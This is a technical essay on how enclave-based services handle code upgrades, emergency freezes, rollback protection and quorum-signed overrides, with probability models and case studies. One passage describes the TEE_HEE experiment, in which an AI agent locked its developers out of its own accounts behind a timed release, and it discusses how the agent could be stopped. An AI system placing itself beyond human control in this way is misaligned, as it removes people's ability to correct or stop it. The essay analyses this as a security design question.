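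Take any use $P$ of a secret that a program could carry out, such as reading one complaint, freezing an account or sending every record to a third party. Someone can write a program that does $P$. If $K$ special signers approve its measurement, the old enclave gives it the secret, and $P$ becomes possible. It makes no difference whether the old code forbade $P$ or allowed it only with more signatures. If the same people hold both powers, and the old code required $t_P$ signatures for $P$, the number that is really needed is

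$$\min(t_P,\ K)$$

Suppose a service requires seven of eight signers to release a single record but only six of them to approve an upgrade. Six signers can then release the record by approving new code that releases it. The threshold for upgrades should therefore be at least as high as the threshold for any narrower power.

The limits that a successor version can drop include the upgrade rule itself, so users who trusted the original signers could end up depending on people they have never heard of.

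EConfidante's complainants check the measurement before they file, so they could refuse to use a harmful new release. But the shared key would still let that release decrypt complaints already in the ledger. The special signers would therefore need to inspect each release as carefully as the first, because if they checked only that it came from the usual developer, the developer would be the one deciding. Chen and Zhang left updates out of MAGE because each release would need this inspection.

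*Keys in the Clouds* proposes asking each user for consent. This would limit the problem, but it would work badly for harassment complaints. If someone never answered the request, their complaint would stay with the old program and could not match any complaint filed with the new one.

### Version numbers and permanent clauses

A rule that version numbers may only rise prevents the key from going back to older code, but it does not restrict what newer code does. Corrupt signers can give a harmful program the next number. If the rule accepts any higher number, they can also approve a version with the largest number the field can hold, after which the rule would reject every fix. Requiring exactly the next number avoids this, but an enclave that missed three releases must upgrade through each one in order.

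A higher version number also does not remove the old program. In the pseudo-code, version 1 still has the shared key after it sends a copy to version 2. The operator can restart the faulty version 1 from its sealed file, and it will have no record that a successor exists. EConfidante's administrators could stop version 1 by letting its leases expire, as long as fewer than $k$ of them want to keep it running. QuorumOS has a related problem with its signers. If enough members of a manifest set become corrupt, the honest members may want to replace the set, but enclaves started under the old set will still obey it. QuorumOS advises operators to retire all such enclaves as soon as possible.

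Designers might instead require successors to keep certain clauses, such as "never output an unmatched complaint" or "never reduce the number of signers". The old enclave cannot enforce this from an attestation, because a measurement is a hash and doesn't show what a program does. It can, however, compare data that the new enclave declares separately, as QuorumOS does when it requires the new manifest to name the same approvers as the old one. But the approvers also choose the new version of QuorumOS, so they could approve a modified version that starts with the correct manifest and then ignores it.

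A clause can be permanent if the code that enforces it is never replaced. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (2022) proposes binding a small general-purpose framework, rather than the application, to the enclave. The developer sends application code to the framework, which runs it in a sandbox that prevents it from affecting the rest of the system. The framework also adds a hash of each version to a log that allows only additions, so a developer cannot erase the evidence of a malicious version. The developer can keep changing the application, but no change to it can remove the sandbox or the log.

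The log shows that the code changed, but it does not stop a harmful version from using whatever data the framework gives it. For stronger protection, EConfidante's designers could put the shared key and the decision to release a complaint in the permanent part, and let developers replace only the code that compares names. That code could still report a false match, so the permanent part would have to verify matches, and each check added there is more code that nobody can repair.

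### Accepting code by proof

An enclave could also check whether new code is acceptable itself. Birgersson, Artho and Balliu built such a system, TRUVALT, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden and describe it in *Trust and Verify* (2025). It uses Dafny, a programming language with a tool that automatically checks whether code meets a written specification.

The enclave's measurement covers the main program, the Dafny tool and a specification for each replaceable function. The developer sends each function's code later, as data. The enclave combines this code with the specification and runs Dafny on the result. If Dafny finds a proof, it translates the function into Python, and the enclave seals the translation to disk and uses it from then on. Otherwise, the enclave keeps using the previous version. Updates don't change the measurement, so users inspect the specification once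 rather than examining each update. No signers have to approve updates, and users don't have to trust the developer.

In one test, Birgersson and colleagues replaced one sorting method with another, and the enclave accepted both under a specification that required a sorted list with the same contents. In another, they changed "more than half" to "at least half" in a vote-counting function, and the enclave rejected it. They also submitted 771 files from a public collection of Dafny programs, after excluding those their version of Dafny could not verify. The enclave verified 747, so it might occasionally reject a correct repair. Verification took a mean of 168 seconds, about 90 times as long as outside the enclave. They attribute the slowdown to the large amount of memory Dafny needs. Functions already accepted ran about 50 per cent slower than outside, which is acceptable for many services.

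The main weakness is the specification, because code can satisfy every written condition and still do harm. One example is a service that tells taxi companies how many cars are in a zone without revealing where any particular car is. The specification requires only that the answer be zero or greater than 100. If the zones are numbered from zero, a function could ignore the query and return 101 plus the zone number of the first taxi on the list. Dafny would accept it, and the answer would reveal that taxi's position. Another condition could forbid this trick, but whoever writes the specification would have to anticipate every such leak. Dafny has no built-in analysis of where secret information flows. An extension adds one, but it depends on an old version of another programming language, and Birgersson and colleagues could not use it.

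TRUVALT's prototype also assumes that somebody has already removed any illegal characters and statements a malicious developer might include, although the developer is the party TRUVALT is meant to guard against. A specification's conditions on a function's inputs help Dafny find a proof, but the translated program does not enforce them. The operator can restore an older accepted version from disk. Birgersson and colleagues consider this harmless apart from a possible loss of speed, because the old version met the same specification. But if the old version leaked information in a way the specification did not cover, restoring it would bring back the leak.

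A specification for EConfidante could require that the message to the authorities include only complaints with a match. This is a precise condition on the output of the scanning code, which is 245 lines long in the prototype. Dafny cannot handle randomness, so the developers would have to keep key generation outside the replaceable part.

Proof removes the need to trust a signer's judgement only for repairs within the specification. If the specification is wrong, or researchers find a fault in the verifier, the enclave needs a new measurement. Developers must therefore include an override for the specification and verifier in advance, and whoever can use it can install a specification that permits anything. In the earlier custody example, a correct specification of the daily limit would have kept the faulty program out. If the specification had instead required the program to approve every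 transfer below the limit, the enclave would have rejected the repair.

### Updates enforced by firmware

TRUVALT controls what new code may do, while a protocol for RISC-V processors mainly controls how one version takes over from another. RISC-V is an open processor design that many manufacturers can use. Its enclaves depend on a security monitor, firmware with the highest privileges that creates, measures and isolates them. Wilde and colleagues extended this monitor with a toolkit called Keyfort, intended for cars and other connected devices. An update goes through these steps:

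1. An authorised party, such as the car's manufacturer, tells the monitor which software it wants to update and to which version. The monitor checks the party's public key and confirms that one older version is present.
2. The operating system loads the new enclave. The monitor measures it but does not let it run yet.
3. The party names both enclaves and their measurements. The monitor checks the measurements, confirms that both enclaves have the same software identifier, and requires a higher version number for the new one.
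4. The old enclave obtains a temporary key from the monitor, encrypts its data with it and stops accepting input.
5. The monitor pauses the old enclave and starts the new one, which obtains the same temporary key and decrypts the data.
6. The new enclave confirms that it has the data. The monitor records the new version, destroys the old enclave and lets the new one accept input.

The monitor derives the temporary key from a fresh random seed $s$ and the two measurements:

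$$k_{\text{temp}} = H(s,\ m_{\text{old}},\ m_{\text{new}})$$

A different program cannot obtain the key, and data from a failed update is useless in a later one. If an update fails before the monitor destroys the old enclave, the old enclave resumes.

This solves the problem with version 1 that the pseudo-code left open. The monitor keeps the number of the latest version in storage that resists rollback, and it will not start an older one even if the operator still has the program and its sealed files. Without such storage, the protection lasts only until the device restarts. The update and migration functions added about 540 lines to the trusted firmware. On a test board, the service was unavailable for less than 10 milliseconds when the enclave held up to 16 KB of data, and for 2.9 seconds when it held 1 MB.

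Keyfort does not check what the new program does with the data. A certificate ties the program to a software identifier and a version number, and a single authorised party can start the update. A manufacturer that controls both can replace a program that protects the driver's data with one that reports every journey, and the monitor will transfer the data to it without interruption. To prevent this, the monitor could require special signatures before step 3 or accept only code that a verifier has proved to meet a fixed specification. Whoever can update the monitor's own firmware could remove either check.

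## Emergency powers to stop, freeze, restore or release

Approved new code can do anything with the old program's secrets, so replacing the code gives far more power than a small problem requires. Developers can write narrower powers into the first version. The word "override" covers several of these, which differ in what they require and how much harm they can do.

| Power | Does it need a path in the code? | Harm if someone misuses it | Is it reversible? |
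|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the enclave | No for the operator of a single host; yes if the stop must bind several hosts | Users lose the service | Yes, if the sealed data survives |
| Freeze some functions | Yes | Users cannot reach their money or data | Yes, apart from losses in the meantime |
| Restore earlier state | Yes if the enclave rejects old state; otherwise the operator can already do it | Valid transactions disappear and cancelled passwords work again | Only if someone kept the newer state, and never for effects outside the enclave |
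| Release a secret to a named party | Yes | The recipient can use and copy the secret | No |
| Replace the code | Yes, or a rule of access that admits new code | All of the above | Another upgrade can replace the code, but leaked secrets stay leaked |

Suppose the custody company from the earlier example learns that a thief is emptying accounts through small transfers. Switching off the machine would stop the thief but also lock out every honest customer. A freeze could block outgoing transfers while still letting customers check their balances and change stolen passwords, but only if the developers wrote such a mode into the program.

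Restoring yesterday's state would make things worse. The stolen money has already moved on a public ledger outside the enclave, so the restored records would show coins that the company no longer has. They would also omit today's transfers, so even a correct daily limit would let the thief spend the day's allowance again. Restoring old state resets any limit that relies on a stored count, including a limit on password guesses.

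Release is the most dangerous of the narrow powers, because no later order can revoke the copies a recipient makes. Developers can reduce the risk by having the enclave use a secret once instead of releasing it. To pay a dead customer's heir, for example, the enclave could sign a single transfer to the heir's address and keep the signing key. This doesn't help if every enclave has failed and someone must rebuild the service from its encrypted data. The Confidential Consortium Framework has recovery shares for that case.

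### Stopping one host or several

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who controls the host and can delay a program indefinitely or crash it. An honest operator who hosts the only copy of an enclave can stop it the same way.

Other people cannot. If customers or a regulator want to stop an enclave that its operator wants to keep running, a function that halts on receipt of a signed order is of little use, because the operator can simply not deliver the order. The same difficulty arises with several hosts. Each can switch off its own machine, but a single host that refuses can keep an independent copy running. (A replicated service that needs a majority of its machines is easier to stop, because it halts when half of them are off.)

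A binding stop therefore works better if the enclave runs only while it has a recent approval, as EConfidante's agents do with their leases. The approvers stop the enclave by not renewing its approval, and an operator who blocks their messages only makes it stop sooner.

Suppose an approval lasts $L$ hours and the approvers renew it every $r$ hours. A decision to stop takes effect within $L$ hours. If the approvers become unreachable by accident, the service continues for at least $L - r$ hours. With $L = 24$ and $r = 6$, a harmful program could run for up to a day after the decision, and the service could keep running through an 18-hour network failure. Shorter approvals make the stop faster, but shorter network failures could then interrupt the service.

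Developers also have to decide what the enclave does when approvals stop arriving. If it erases its keys, a lost connection can destroy everything it protects. If it releases its secrets, as a "dead man's switch" would, the operator can trigger the release by unplugging a network cable. The operator can always block approvals, and so can trigger any power that takes effect when they stop. The safest response is usually to refuse further work, keep the sealed data and resume when a new approval arrives.

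All this assumes the enclave can tell when an approval has expired. If the operator sets the clock back, a one-day approval can last indefinitely. An approval could instead cover a fixed number of actions, such as the next 1,000 transfers. The operator could still spread those transfers over years, but the approvers would know how many could happen without further approval.

### How an operator can defeat an order

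A freeze order has to pass through the operator's network to reach the enclave, and the enclave has to remember it on the operator's disk. Suppose the custody company's operator is working with the thief. Three authorised signers sign an order to freeze transfers, and the operator has several ways to get round it:

- He can hold the order back. To the enclave, an order that never arrives looks the same as no order at all.
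- He can replay an old message. If the signers lifted an earlier freeze in March, he can deliver the March message again after the new freeze. Its signatures are still genuine.
- He can restore old state. The enclave accepts the freeze and seals a record of it to disk. The operator stops the enclave and restarts it with the file from an hour earlier.
- He can start a second copy from the same file and deliver the order to only one of them.

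Sealing does not prevent the third attack. As *TEE Is Not a Healer* (2025) notes, after a restart an enclave can check whether it wrote a piece of sealed state, but not whether that state is the latest. The enclave in the example would open the old file, find it authentic and continue making transfers.

### Orders that work only once

Signers can prevent simple replays by giving each order a number. The enclave stores the number $n$ of the next order it will accept and checks a signature over

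$$(\text{enclave's public key},\ \text{action},\ n,\ H(\text{relevant state}))$$

where $H$ is a hash function. After carrying out the order, the enclave raises $n$ by one. The message that lifted the freeze in March had number 7, so an enclave that now expects number 9 rejects it. The public key prevents the operator from using the order on a different enclave.

The last part ties the order to the situation the signers were responding to. For a release, it could be the hash of the record they agreed to disclose, so that the operator cannot substitute another record before delivering the order. A freeze should not depend on a hash of the whole state, because any transfer made before the order arrived would change the hash and invalidate the order.

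The number $n$ is part of the stored state. An operator who restores a file from before order 7 also restores the old value of $n$, and order 7 works again. The enclave needs a record of its progress that the operator cannot roll back.

### Counters in hardware

Burke and colleagues describe how several systems use a monotonic counter, a number that can go up but never down. The enclave hashes all its data into a single digest, combines the digest with the counter's current value and signs the result. When it reads the data back, it checks that the signed value equals the counter. A file from before the freeze has a lower value, so the enclave rejects it.

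The order of the steps matters because the operator can crash the enclave between any two of them. If the enclave raises the counter before it saves the new file, a crash can leave it with no file that matches the counter. If it saves the file first, a crash leaves the old file valid, and the signers' order has no effect. Saving first is better, provided that the enclave sends the signers a signed receipt only after it has raised the counter. Until they receive it, the signers should assume that transfers are continuing.

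Some SGX machines had such counters, but they were slow and wore out. *CRISP* (2024), a paper on protected storage for cloud programs, lists a limit of about 1.05 million writes, at 80 to 250 milliseconds each. Gregor and colleagues reached only 13 increments a second with PALÆMON. At that speed, the counter would reach its limit in about 22 hours. Neither the speed nor the wear matters for a service that gives a few emergency orders a year. But if the counter rises only for emergency orders, the operator can still restore any file written since the last order, including one from before the thief used up the day's allowance.

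Newer hardware often lacks counters. According to Burke and colleagues, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV have none, so developers must add a separate security chip or use a counter service on other machines.

### ROTE: counters held by other machines

*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes a service that protects enclaves against rollback. A single machine cannot prevent rollback efficiently, so processors on several machines store one another's counters in enclave memory. When an application enclave changes its state, it sends its new counter value to the group and waits for enough confirmations before relying on the change. After a restart, it retrieves the latest value from the group and rejects any older file.

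The number of confirmations matters because some helpers may be offline or may have lost their memory. If $q$ of $n$ helpers confirm each update and $q$ must answer after a restart, the two groups have at least

$$2q - n$$

helpers in common. With five helpers and $q = 3$, at least one helper that answers also received the latest value. With $q = 4$, at least three did, so the correct value survives even if two of these have forgotten it. The service then stops working as soon as two helpers are offline.

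Counters in memory are fast and don't wear out. Matetic and colleagues measured 1 to 2 milliseconds of extra delay for each state update on a fast network. They also claim that an attacker can break the protection only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state.

That may be easy for an operator who owns all the machines. Gregor and colleagues consider ROTE less robust than hardware counters. Its value for an emergency order depends heavily on who runs the helpers. If separate organisations run them, the custody company cannot erase a freeze by restarting its own data centre. *ReplicaTEE* (2018) points out that an administrator must choose the helpers before applications can use the service, and that the group is then fixed. But a service that lasts for many years will have to replace some of them.

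### Nimble: a record that every enclave must consult

Angel, Basu and colleagues (2023) designed *Nimble* for cloud providers, which routinely replace machines. It provides ledgers that applications can add entries to but nobody can remove entries from. The ledgers are kept in ordinary storage. Small trusted programs called endorsers, each running in its own enclave, keep the latest position of each ledger in memory. To read the newest entry, an application sends a nonce, as in attestation, and a majority of endorsers must sign the nonce together with the ledger's latest position.

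The provider can replace endorsers with a protocol that closes the old group and then starts the new one from the same position. Angel and colleagues verified the core protocol in Dafny, the language TRUVALT uses. But if more than half of the endorsers lose their memory at once, nobody can prove which entry is the latest, and the ledger cannot continue.

A ledger like this could make a freeze binding on many hosts. The signers would add their order to it, and every custody enclave would have to read the latest entry before making a transfer. An operator who blocked an enclave from reading the ledger would also block the transfer. The enclaves would not depend on someone delivering the order, but customers could not pay anyone while the ledger was unreachable.

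A transfer can still get past a freeze if the operator pauses the enclave after it reads the ledger. Suppose the enclave finds no freeze at noon, the operator pauses it, and the signers add a freeze at 12:05. When the enclave resumes at one o'clock, it still acts on what it read at noon. To prevent this, the enclave can add each transfer to the ledger on condition that nothing has been added since its last read, and sign the transfer only once the ledger confirms the entry. A freeze added in the meantime then makes the entry fail. A transfer recorded before the freeze was valid at the time, even if the payment goes out later.

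A faster approach is to let users detect the attack afterwards. In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017), clients jointly keep track of a service's history, so they notice if the operator has restored an old state or shown different clients different versions. In one test, the method was 96 to 2,063 times faster than a simulated hardware counter, which allowed about 12 operations a second. However, a counter reveals the attack immediately. A delay may be acceptable if the company can still correct its records, but late detection does little to help someone whose secret the enclave has already released.

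### Restoring earlier state with permission

A strict counter also blocks legitimate restorations. If a faulty release has corrupted customers' records, the company may need to restore yesterday's file, but the enclave will reject it as an attack. Burke and colleagues built the Rebound system to allow such restorations while still blocking rollback attacks.

Adding a "restore" command to an ordinary counter is not enough to make restoring safe. An administrator would choose from a list of saved versions, which is also stored on the operator's disk. The operator could supply an old list with its genuine old signature and lead the administrator to restore a version with a known security hole, perhaps one the company has since banned. Burke and colleagues call this a second-order rollback attack.

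Rebound sends every change through a separate trusted program, which keeps the history of versions and the rules for restoring them. The latest signed state covers both, so an old copy of either fails the check. Restoring a version moves the counter forward like any other change, and the log records who ordered it and why. Administrators can also mark a version as ineligible. When Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on software releases, it added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5 per cent to the time for complex ones.

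An authorised person can still misuse the command, and the misuse may appear in the log only after the harm is done. For the custody company, a safer rule would restore the records but keep the newer daily totals, cancelled passwords and order numbers. The developers would have to separate those items from the rest of the data before launch.

### Release after seven days: the TEE_HEE experiment

Developers from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research group Flashbots, tried a release by timer in October 2024. They wanted to prove that an AI agent called TEE_HEE controlled its own account on X, formerly Twitter, with no person posting on its behalf. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how they put the agent's program in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX and transferred the account to it:

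1. The developers gave the program the password of an email account. It checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it had generated itself.
2. It logged in to X, set another new password and linked the account to that email address. It also removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
3. It obtained an access token for reading and posting.
4. It produced an attestation that contained the account's name, as evidence that the measured program had taken control.

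The developers could then no longer log in or use the "reset password" function. But they had written the program to print the account's credentials to its debug log seven days after launch, so that a human administrator could recover the account or hand it to another agent. Phala's *We Know the Truth of AI Agent* (2024) dates the launch to 29 October, so the credentials were due for release on 5 November.

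*Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, an anonymous post promoting a rival crypto project, claims that X later suspended the account after a complaint and blocked access for six days. Neither this post nor the developers' description confirms that the program printed the credentials or that anyone recovered the account. The experiment therefore clearly shows how to write a timed release, but it is weak evidence that one works in practice.

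The timer required no signers, who could have taken bribes or failed to give their approval, but it also could not respond to an emergency. If the agent had begun posting threats on the first day, the developers would have had to wait six more days for the password. The program would have released the password even if nothing had gone wrong. The write-up does not specify which clock the program used. If the operator could set that clock, they could have obtained the password on the first day by moving it forward.

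Stopping the agent was much easier. The developers note that they could "simply pull the power plug on the single machine that runs it". The agent also reached its language model through an outside company, OpenRouter, and posted on a platform that could suspend it. Either company could have silenced it without using any function in the enclave's code.

But shutting down the agent before the seventh day could have prevented the release. The write-up describes no saved copy of the password, and the email account had no recovery options. If the password existed only in the machine's memory, an early shutdown would have locked everyone out of the account permanently. The agent also held the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, which the timed release did not cover.

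The attestation signed on the first day was still genuine after the seventh, but it no longer proved that the agent alone controlled the account, because the release let an administrator read the password. Followers could know this only if they had read the program or the developers' description and noted the date.

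## Quorum-signed upgrades: thresholds, delays and deadlock

TEE_HEE's timer needed nobody's approval, but it could not react to events. Designers who want people to judge each case usually give the override to a quorum, so that an upgrade goes ahead once $k$ of $n$ named signers approve it. EConfidante's special leases, QuorumOS's manifest sets and PALÆMON's boards all follow this pattern. The designers must choose $k$, $n$ and the signers, and decide whether an approved change takes effect immediately or after a delay.

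A quorum can fail through capture or deadlock. In a capture, one party gains control of enough signers to use the override alone. In a deadlock, too few signers are able or willing to approve even an urgent action. Raising $k$ makes capture harder and deadlock more likely.

### The chances of capture and deadlock

Suppose an attacker controls each signer with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that he controls one particular set of $i$ signers and none of the rest is $p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$, and there are $\binom{n}{i}$ such sets. He captures the override if he controls $k$ or more signers, so

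$$P_{\text{capture}} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose also that each signer is unavailable with probability $q$ when an emergency comes, because of illness, a lost key or a refusal. The others can still reach $k$ approvals as long as no more than $n-k$ signers are missing. Deadlock therefore has the probability

$$P_{\text{deadlock}} = \sum_{j=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

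Take a 3-of-5 rule with $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.10$. The attacker controls exactly three signers with a probability of 0.113%, exactly four with 0.003%, and all five with 0.00003%, which makes about 0.12% in total. Three, four or five signers are missing with probabilities of 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, or about 0.86% together. The same sums for other rules give:

| Rule | Capture | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
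| 1-of-1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.013% | 27% |
| 2-of-4 | 1.4% | 0.37% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 6-of-8 | 0.00004% | 3.8% |

A 5-of-5 rule is almost impossible to capture, but on these numbers it deadlocks in two emergencies out of five. Two companies that distrust each other might choose 2-of-2 so that each has a veto, but they would be unable to act in nearly one emergency out of five. Adding signers can reduce the risk of both capture and deadlock. A 6-of-8 rule is about as hard to capture as 5-of-5, with less than a tenth of the deadlock risk.

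The International Association for Cryptologic Research's 2025 election deadlocked after a trustee lost his decryption key. The voting software had split the key among three trustees and needed all three to read the result. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reproduces the association's admission that the trustee had lost his key by mistake, so nobody could ever learn who had won. According to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), the association is switching to a two-of-three system. On the table's figures, that cuts the risk of deadlock from 27% to 2.8% but raises the risk of capture from 0.013% to 0.73%.

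The formulas are optimistic, partly because a corrupt signer can also refuse to approve a genuine repair. If each signer has a 0.15 probability of being corrupt or unavailable, the deadlock risk of a 3-of-5 rule triples to 2.7%.

The two probabilities also cover different lengths of time, since unavailability matters only during an emergency, while a thief can collect keys over years. Suppose each key has a yearly theft risk of $p = 0.05$ and nobody replaces stolen keys. After ten years the attacker holds each key with probability $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$, and the chance that he holds enough keys to satisfy a 3-of-5 rule has grown from 0.12% to 32%. If the signers replace all their keys every year, the ten-year figure is about 1.2%. But where developers have compiled the signers' keys into the enclave, as in EConfidante, replacing one requires an upgrade.

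### Whether a quorum is safer than the code alone

The alternative to a quorum is to have no override and trust the code. Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2025) compares the two options for rollups in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*. Rollups process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and report the results back to it. A rollup's proof system is the code that decides which results are valid, and often a security council can overrule it.

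He assumes that each council member is "broken" with a probability of 10%, and that a broken member both signs wrong things and fails to sign right ones. If four of seven members can overrule the code at will, the rollup fails when four are broken, which has a probability of 0.27%. If overruling takes six of eight, there are two ways to fail. Either the code fails while at least three members are broken, so that the council cannot correct it, or at least six are broken and force a false result themselves. With $x$ for the probability that the code fails:

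$$P_{\text{4-of-7}} = 0.0027, \qquad P_{\text{6-of-8}} \approx 0.0381\,x + 0.000023, \qquad P_{\text{no override}} = x$$

The 6-of-8 council is the safest choice if $x$ is between about 0.0024% and 7.1%, the points where its risk equals that of an alternative. Below that range, the council is more dangerous than the bugs it could fix. Above it, the code is so unreliable that a council that is easier to convene is safer. If the code has a 1% chance of failing, a 6-of-8 override reduces the overall risk to about 0.04%.

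Few developers could honestly claim a risk below 0.0024% for a first release, so under the model, it is better to have an override with a high threshold. The model somewhat understates the harm of capture for an enclave, because signers who approve a malicious successor can take every secret the enclave holds.

### Signers who fail together

All these figures assume that signers fail independently. Suppose three of the custody company's five signers are its own employees, and that anything affecting one of them, such as a court order or a dishonest director, affects all three. The employees then act as a single signer with three votes. Whoever controls them can approve an upgrade, and nobody can approve one without them, because the two outsiders have only two votes. The 3-of-5 rule therefore has the same risks as a single signer, 5% for capture and 10% for deadlock.

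Signers with different employers may still all approve upgrades through the same wallet program, where a false display can trick them all into signing the wrong measurement. They may live in the same country, where one court can give orders to all of them. They may also all rely on the developer's summary of what a release does, which would let a developer get a harmful release signed by lying in the summary, without stealing any keys.

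Buterin lists collusion, coercion and a common hack among the ways in which council members can fail together. The usual safeguard is to place enough signers outside the main organisation to block it. Under a $k$-of-$n$ rule that takes at least

$$n - k + 1$$

outsiders, which is three for a 6-of-8 council. The organisation then has at most five votes and needs one more.

The safeguard helps, but much less than the table suggests. If the five insiders fail together and the three outsiders fail separately, an attacker must capture the organisation (a 5% chance) and at least one outsider (14%). These chances multiply to a capture risk of about 0.7%, thousands of times the 0.00004% for eight independent signers. The deadlock risk rises to about 10%, because the outsiders cannot act without the organisation. Buterin himself calls the requirement "far from perfect".

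### An easier emergency route

Developers who fear deadlock often add an emergency route with fewer signatures. Suppose the custody company needs all five signers for an ordinary upgrade but lets any two approve an urgent one. The risk of deadlock in an emergency drops from 41% to 0.05%. The risk of capture rises from 0.00003% to 2.3%, because an attacker with two keys can declare an emergency. If either of two routes is enough, then

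$$P_{\text{capture}} \geq \max(P_1, P_2), \qquad P_{\text{deadlock}} \leq \min(Q_1, Q_2)$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the capture and deadlock risks of the separate routes. Requiring both routes reverses the effect, making capture harder and deadlock easier. The five signatures on an ordinary upgrade still show users that everyone agreed, but they do not protect the secrets from any two of the signers.

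An emergency route can be safer if the enclave can verify the emergency. Most enclaves cannot, because a program may be unable to distinguish theft through one of its own bugs from normal operation.

### Votes and recovery shares in CCF

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) runs one service on several machines, called nodes, each in its own enclave. The organisations that govern the service are its members. Microsoft's *Common Governance Operations* explains that a new node can join only if the members trust its code. On SGX, members vote on adding a measurement to a table or removing one, according to Microsoft's *Intel SGX*. Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP* lists similar votes for AMD's protected virtual machines, and separate votes on the security policy that fixes which container image may run.

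Approved changes have no built-in waiting period. In Microsoft's example, one member proposes a new encryption key for the ledger's future transactions, two others vote in favour, and the service switches to the new key immediately. For a code upgrade, the members first vote in the new measurement. The operators then replace the old nodes one at a time, stopping each one and starting a new one in its place. If they stopped most of the old nodes at once, those remaining could not form the majority that has to agree before a new node joins, so the service would be stuck even if every member were available and in favour.

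If a majority of nodes fails, the operators have to rebuild the service from its encrypted ledger, and the members hold the key shares needed to decrypt it. CCF encrypts the ledger's key with a second key and splits the second key into shares, one for each recovery member, any $k$ of which can restore it. According to Microsoft, the operators first restart nodes from a copy of the ledger, which restores only the public transactions. The members then inspect the new configuration, vote to accept it and submit their shares.

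The default for $k$ is risky. Unless the operators set a threshold when they start the service, CCF requires shares from all the initial members. With five members and $q = 0.10$, the encrypted data would be unrecoverable in 41% of disasters, unless the missing members turned up later. Members can vote to change the threshold to any number from one to the current number of recovery members. They have to do so while the service is running, because a later vote cannot lower the threshold for shares already in the ledger.

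Members with enough votes to pass a proposal can bypass a high recovery threshold by setting it to one or by approving code that reveals the data.

### Secret Network's emergency upgrade

Secret Network runs smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) inside SGX enclaves to keep the contracts' data encrypted. Validators operate the machines and sign each block. A validator's voting power depends on how many coins it and its supporters have staked, or locked up as security. All the enclaves share a secret seed from which they derive the keys to the contracts' data.

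An ordinary upgrade starts with a vote by coin holders. After the vote, someone sends a confirmation message with the new measurement, and the enclave accepts the message if it appears in a properly signed block. The enclave does not verify the vote itself. According to *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing*, the developers first planned to have it do so with cryptographic proofs but found this too cumbersome. The validators' ordinary software is supposed to discard a confirmation that no vote supports, but validators with enough voting power could change that software and approve a successor without a vote.

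The emergency upgrade is for when a new enclave is so faulty that the network can't produce blocks, so it doesn't need a working blockchain. The validators sign the measurement of a repaired enclave, and an operator gives the signatures to the previous enclave. The previous enclave still has its sealed copy of the seed and exports the seed to the repaired one.

The published accounts disagree on how many validators must sign an upgrade. *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing*, written before the release, describes a requirement for both at least 66% of the voting power and a minimum number of listed validators. *Secret Network v 1.18*, the release announcement, describes a requirement for either 66% of the voting power or 11 of 25 validators on a list in the enclave's code. It explains the second option as a safeguard in case validators with over 34% of the power refuse or are unable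 to sign. That reason makes sense only if the listed validators can approve an upgrade on their own, so the developers probably released the either-or version. For blocks, the enclave does check both total voting power and a minimum number of listed validators, according to *Enhancing Robustness of Current Validator Set in Secret Node Enclave*.

If so, any 11 listed validators can move the seed to new code, however few coins they have. With the earlier values of $p$ and $q$, the formulas give a probability of about one in 90 million for capture and about one in 800 million for deadlock. Numbers that small mostly mean that a common cause of failure, rather than independent failures, is now the main danger for a list of this size. The developers tried to reduce that danger by choosing a mix of institutions, projects and long-standing community members. They also planned to test the procedure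 on the live network without interrupting it, which suggests that the old enclave does not check whether there is an emergency.

A quorum rule must also tie approvals to the right network. Anyone can start a private copy of Secret Network with the official enclave, hold all the voting power there and approve a malicious successor. Both the enclave and the approvals would be genuine. If the attacker could swap sealed files between the copy and the real network, the malicious enclave might obtain the real seed. To prevent this, the developers keep all the sealed data in a single file, so that nobody can combine an approval from one network with the seed from another.

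It is unclear whether the developer's signature is still required. In 2023, SCRT Labs' *Request for Feedback* proposed a recovery transaction signed by the company and by all or most of the validators. *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing* dropped that company signature but kept the rule that only builds signed by the company were eligible for an upgrade. The release announcement doesn't mention whether this rule still applies.

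This became important in 2026, when SCRT Labs announced in *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* (2026) that it would end its support for the network on 1 September. The company promised to release the source code under a permissive licence but did not mention the signing key. The licence would let others compile a new enclave, but they could not complete an upgrade if old enclaves still required the company's signature. In *Community Continuance of Secret Network (L1)*, Loud (2026) proposed to keep the network going under new leadership. She estimated that about 7 of roughly 16 signers would have to agree, a third set of figures, with the exact thresholds "to be confirmed".

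The voting power was also less spread out than the number of validators suggests. In the discussion below Loud's later version, *Secret^3*, a supporter reported in August that the network had stopped when its largest validator went offline and had resumed only when it came back. He blamed SCRT Labs and its associates for moving their coins to that validator. SCRT Labs had said in July that it held less than 10% of the coins and had no hidden majority. The network needs two thirds of the voting power to produce blocks, so a single validator with more than a third can stop it. The same validator could also block the 66% emergency route, but it would have at most one vote on the list of 25.

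The coin holders approved Loud's plan on 19 August, and Blockworks' *Secret Token Transparency Filing* describes the resulting upgrade as completed. Neither the vote nor the filing establishes whether the network can replace its enclave without SCRT Labs' key.

### Approved measurements on a blockchain

Other services keep their list of approved measurements in a contract on a public blockchain, where anyone can see changes. One example is Phala's dstack, which runs containers in protected virtual machines. Its key service gives an application its keys only if the contract lists that application's measurements.

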